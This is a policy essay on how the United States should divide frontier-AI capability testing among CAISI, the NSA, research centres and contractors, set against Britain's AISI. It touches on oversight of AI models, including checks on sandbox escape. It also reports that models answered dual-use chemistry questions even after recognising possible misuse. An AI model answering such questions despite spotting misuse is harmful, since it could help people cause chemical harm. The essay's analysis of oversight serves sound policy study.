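On the public record AISI is the strongest tester of the five, though its work is also the most visible to outsiders. It is a civilian body, but its staff make up for that. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) notes that AISI had taken its interim director from GCHQ and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI. The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents for their mid-2026 models, credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, so the count is better evidence of visibility than of skill.

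AISI's main weakness is that most of the companies whose models it tests are American, and it has no legal authority over any of them. An American equivalent would at least answer to the government with jurisdiction over those companies. It would still rely on voluntary agreements, and a new administration could reorganise it as easily as Burnham's government moved AISI.

### Executive Order 14409

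For cyber capabilities, the United States put an intelligence agency in the lead. Section 3 of the White House order of 2 June 2026 requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, when designing both.

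The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read strictly, the phrase refers only to choosing the threshold, but Defense One describes the director as deciding which models meet it, and most readers take the order to cover both decisions. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA. NIST isn't on that list, so the government's main civilian testers have a say in how the test works but aren't guaranteed any part in the director's determination.

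Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners" (such as companies that run critical infrastructure), and help choose those partners. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that offered four days would still be within the order.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, President Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing and said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases. To avoid a delay, testers have to finish while the developer is still making other preparations for release, which favours methods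 that are quicker to set up than fine-tuning.

The order does not authorise compulsory approval before release, so developers can refuse access to their models, though they cannot refuse the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote: "You can decline the program. You can’t decline the label." The order requires officials to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model did. The label carries no penalty, but the government had other powers over a model it feared, and ten days later it used export controls against Anthropic.

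The order also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but couldn't break into a network would fall below the threshold, however dangerous it was. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies further gaps if developers don't take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear which organisations should do the technical work on the benchmarks.

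### The August framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The next day officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies will get the details. Axios couldn't establish whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, a question that matters to AISI.

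Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for records of the framework and quickly received 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly all of the useful content, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

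Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense because developers could train on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and a task built around a real intrusion method would show foreign governments what the NSA knows. Neither reason applies to the rules about how long a review lasts, who gets early access and what happens when the government and a developer disagree. Outsiders need those rules to judge whether a thorough test is possible, and publishing them wouldn't help anyone attack a network.

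### The halt to CAISSI's reports

CAISI's position weakened as the NSA's strengthened. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the centre's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department then removed a section about those agreements from its website without explanation. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees.

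The halt was only partial. The centre's July assessments of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, are public. It can also still publish methods. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments in late November. But evidence about how the centre tests American models, to which it has privileged access, has largely disappeared.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected within weeks, arguing in a letter of 26 June that the centre's published findings help other researchers and had shown businesses the security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to publish its research where possible. Members of Congress asked about the halt again in August. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the director of national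 intelligence, who chairs the White House AI task force, and to the president's science adviser (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). They wanted federal safety standards, independent testing and more rigorous checks on whether models can escape a sandbox, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

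According to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November, CAISI was asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

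The hope of more influence has some basis, because the centre had little influence to lose. Transformer describes it as peripheral to the June decision to block Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The centre seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic switched it off, but the outcome depended more on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Its later tests of the models' safeguards came just before the government lifted the order, though senior officials were also pressing for the order to be lifted. Neither the government nor the companies have to act on the centre's findings.

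British experience suggests that a testing body can be close to the head of government and still report openly. AISI became part of the prime minister's office in 2026 and continued to publish, and the prime minister read its warning aloud in Parliament. CAISSI is also close to the head of government but does not publish. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed one of its findings. But if someone did, outsiders would have no earlier published version to compare, and an informal reporting line leaves little record of who asked for what.

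CAISI still has a good claim to a larger role. It covers biology and chemistry as well as hacking, already holds the agreements with developers, and doesn't use the models it tests to spy on anyone. According to Transformer, many people consider its technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, among the best in Washington. But the centre is small, and its lack of authority is an equally serious weakness. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a proposed bill, would write the centre into law and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. Legal status would make the centre harder to sideline, but the version of the bill before the House in July raised its funding only slightly.

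### The dispute over an NSA lead

The NSA's skill is a strong argument for putting it in charge. Its hackers can tell whether a model's attack would work against a defended network. They also know what foreign intruders can already do, which affects where the threshold should be, because an ability adds less danger if every hostile state already has it than if none does. Even Budd, who wants CAISI to keep publishing, calls the NSA's cyber expertise "world-class" and critical.

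The software flaws that only the NSA knows about could also make unusually good test material. A model may score well on a published flaw because its training data described it, which can't be true of a flaw known only to the NSA. Evaluators could give the model the affected software and see whether it finds the flaw unaided. They would have to run the model inside a classified network, though, because otherwise the developer's logs would record both the software and the discovery.

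But elicitation requires people who can build scaffolds and fine-tune models, as well as people who can hack. The NSA advertises "decades-long" expertise in AI on the web page of its Super Intelligence Security Center, but most of those decades came before large language models. The agency has published no results showing how well it elicits these models' abilities, so although it may be excellent at this, the public and most of Congress can't tell.

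In its proposal *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. A weak test could then leave a dangerous model below the threshold without anyone noticing.

Critics can also point out that the NSA benefits from the capabilities it measures. According to Defense One, the New York Times reported that the agency was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the June order told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA's director,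 General Joshua Rudd, also leads Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* reports that Rudd set up a task force across both organisations to get commercial models onto classified networks.

An agency that wants to use a model for intrusion has a strong reason to find out the most the model can do, which is what elicitation requires, so it isn't obvious that this interest would bias the score downwards. The agency might instead set the threshold too low, because it can ask to see any model it labels as covered early. That would be a nuisance for developers, but it wouldn't leave a dangerous model unexamined.

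The conflict is more serious after the test. Suppose the NSA finds that a model is very good at breaking a type of firewall used by both foreign governments and American hospitals. Telling the developer might lead it to train the ability away or restrict it, and telling the firewall's makers would make the ability useless for spying. The agency faces a similar choice with every software flaw it holds, but an equities process at least brings other departments into those decisions. Under the June order, other officials advise on the designation, but the order doesn't specify who decides what to do with the details.

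There is therefore a good case for having the NSA design cyber tasks and judge attacks. The case for letting it certify its own low scores is much weaker, and neither case extends to biology or chemistry. Certifying its own low scores would also be a problem for a civilian body that tested in secret, though such a body would have fewer reasons to withhold a finding.

### FFRDCs as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to designate certain federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors. They would act as intermediaries between developers and the agencies, which would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, in which outside assessors check cloud services before the federal government authorises them. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because companies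 can't currently tell what would qualify them for early access.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 such centres, sponsored by 12 agencies. They exist to do research that neither the government nor private companies could do as well alone. Each has a long-term relationship with its sponsor, which is supposed to help the centre keep specialists, learn the sponsor's needs and give objective advice. They are attractive for AI testing because they can pay more than the civil service and already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Their agreements also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

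The proposal names four candidate centres, all of which depend on their sponsors: MITRE's national security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The last includes the Princeton centre that works for the NSA. The proposal treats these ties as an advantage because the centres already know the agencies. But a centre that works for the NSA might hesitate to say that the NSA's benchmark is poor. The Software Engineering Institute or Lincoln Laboratory might find it easier, especially if another body, such as NIST, commissioned the check and received the report.

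These centres may also not have the right people. Experience with AI and cybersecurity projects isn't the same as skill at getting the most out of a frontier model, and they would have to recruit from the same small group as CAISSI, though they could offer better pay.

The proposal acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but describes this as manageable. Whether it is depends on how the assessor works. The EU code suggests twenty business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. If the NSA took four weeks and an assessor then did the same, the review would last eight weeks, nearly twice as long as the order allows. The two could work at the same time, but the developer would have to support both at once.

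A spot check would be faster. Suppose the NSA's evaluators record a model as failing at 60 tasks, and better elicitation would in fact solve a fraction $q$ of them. An assessor that retries $n$ of the failed tasks, chosen at random, will solve at least one with a probability of about

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 20% and ten tasks, the chance is about 89%. Five attempts at each of the ten tasks would cost \$3,000 at \$60 a run, the highest figure in AISI's tests. One or two extra successes would show that the first test was too weak and that somebody should look again before release, though not how dangerous the model was. The check works only if the assessor is better at elicitation than the NSA, or at least tries different methods. An assessor that borrowed the agency's scaffold would probably fail at the same tasks and wrongly confirm the agency's result.

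Assessors could do some of the work before any model arrives, without using any of the 30 days. They could examine the benchmark, check that each task is solvable, and check whether the token budget is large enough for the long ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* also proposes a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department. It would develop measurement methods and evaluate models, and it could compete with industry for staff. This would give the United States something closer to AISI, with better pay. The drawback is that a new institution takes time to create, and open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months.

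### What contracting can supply

Private evaluators have the most freedom over pay and can start quickly. The usual worry is that the companies being tested choose them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given AISI's published results, but the claim fairly describes much of the private market. A government contract removes part of this problem because the government picks the vendor.

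DualChem, a test of chemistry knowledge, shows what such a partnership can produce. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI systems, released it in October 2026 under a joint research agreement with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject. Experts put together 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesising compounds, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help a drug company or a poisoner, whereas earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests.

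Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts, and they usually answered even when they identified a possible misuse. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

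CAISSI has about four people on each team and would have struggled to write 600 expert questions itself. Scale has kept the questions private, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. The sample is large enough to place the best model's score within about four points either way. Scale says it could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about.

The score still depends on how hard the evaluator tries to draw out the model's capabilities. If the best model scores 67% with one attempt at each question, an evaluator has to find out what it scores with search tools, several attempts or a little fine-tuning. Accuracy also doesn't directly show how much a novice gains, because the novice might have found the same answer online or might misunderstand a correct one. Measuring that takes a trial with people. Even with these better questions, a government needs a team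 that can judge how far to trust the results.

Speed wasn't a great advantage here either, as the first test came out 20 months after Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025. Hiring a vendor also doesn't guarantee independence. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. A vendor has little room for favouritism when it runs a fixed set of questions, but it would have much more if it were hired to elicit the most from a model made by one of its owner's competitors.

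Scale's head of policy said the government has to analyse the results and make the decisions. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would apply a similar division of work to audits. The bill would move CAISSI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and CAISSI would license private bodies to audit frontier models. Developers would have to employ an auditor but wouldn't have to follow its advice. To license auditors well, CAISSI would need to recognise a poor elicitation attempt, which takes some of the same skill as making a good one.

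### Dividing the work

Each organisation lacks something, so the obvious answer is for them to work together. Britain already does this to some extent. AISI, a civilian body, deals with the developers, has access to their models and runs the tests, while part of GCHQ helps with security and contributes its expertise. The NSA's British counterparts said they got Mythos Preview through AISI.

In an American version, CAISI could be the single point of contact for developers and run the main tests in cyber, biology and chemistry. The NSA would supply classified tasks and judge whether the attacks were realistic, and the Energy Department's laboratories could do the same for weapons. Contractors would build question sets and cyber ranges, and an FFRDC would spot-check the failures. Budd's letter supports one part of this arrangement, the joint work between CAISI and the NSA.

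Combining several bodies has drawbacks. If they test in turn, the last gets the least time. A queue can also shut a tester out. In September, for example, the White House asked developers to hold models back from AISI until American agencies had finished. More people would also hold dangerous material. Responsibility can be spread so thinly that nobody is to blame for a missed capability, so one office needs to sign the result.

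That office is the one that needs elicitation skill. A low score leads to no action, and checking it means repeating some of the elicitation. Under the June order, the NSA's director declares whether a model is above or below the threshold, so the agency needs either a good elicitation team or measurements from a body that has one. It can't rely only on reports from companies and contractors.

The case for putting the main team in the civilian body is stronger. Machine-learning researchers who want to publish are more likely to join it, it can use the same methods on biology as on hacking, and it has no operational use for the abilities it finds. Some of the team would need clearance to work with the NSA's tasks. The NSA would keep a smaller group that could challenge the results, just as CAISSI's staff could challenge the NSA's threshold.

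This judgement would change if the best elicitation depended on classified examples. If a few dozen real intrusion records raised a model's score far more than any public training data, most of the useful work would have to happen inside the NSA, and an outside check would matter even more. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle this.

In December 2026 CAISSI was too small to take on the main role, and building it up would take at least a budget cycle. In the meantime, the NSA will be making the cyber designations, and an FFRDC could start retrying a sample of the NSA's failed tasks under existing contracts.
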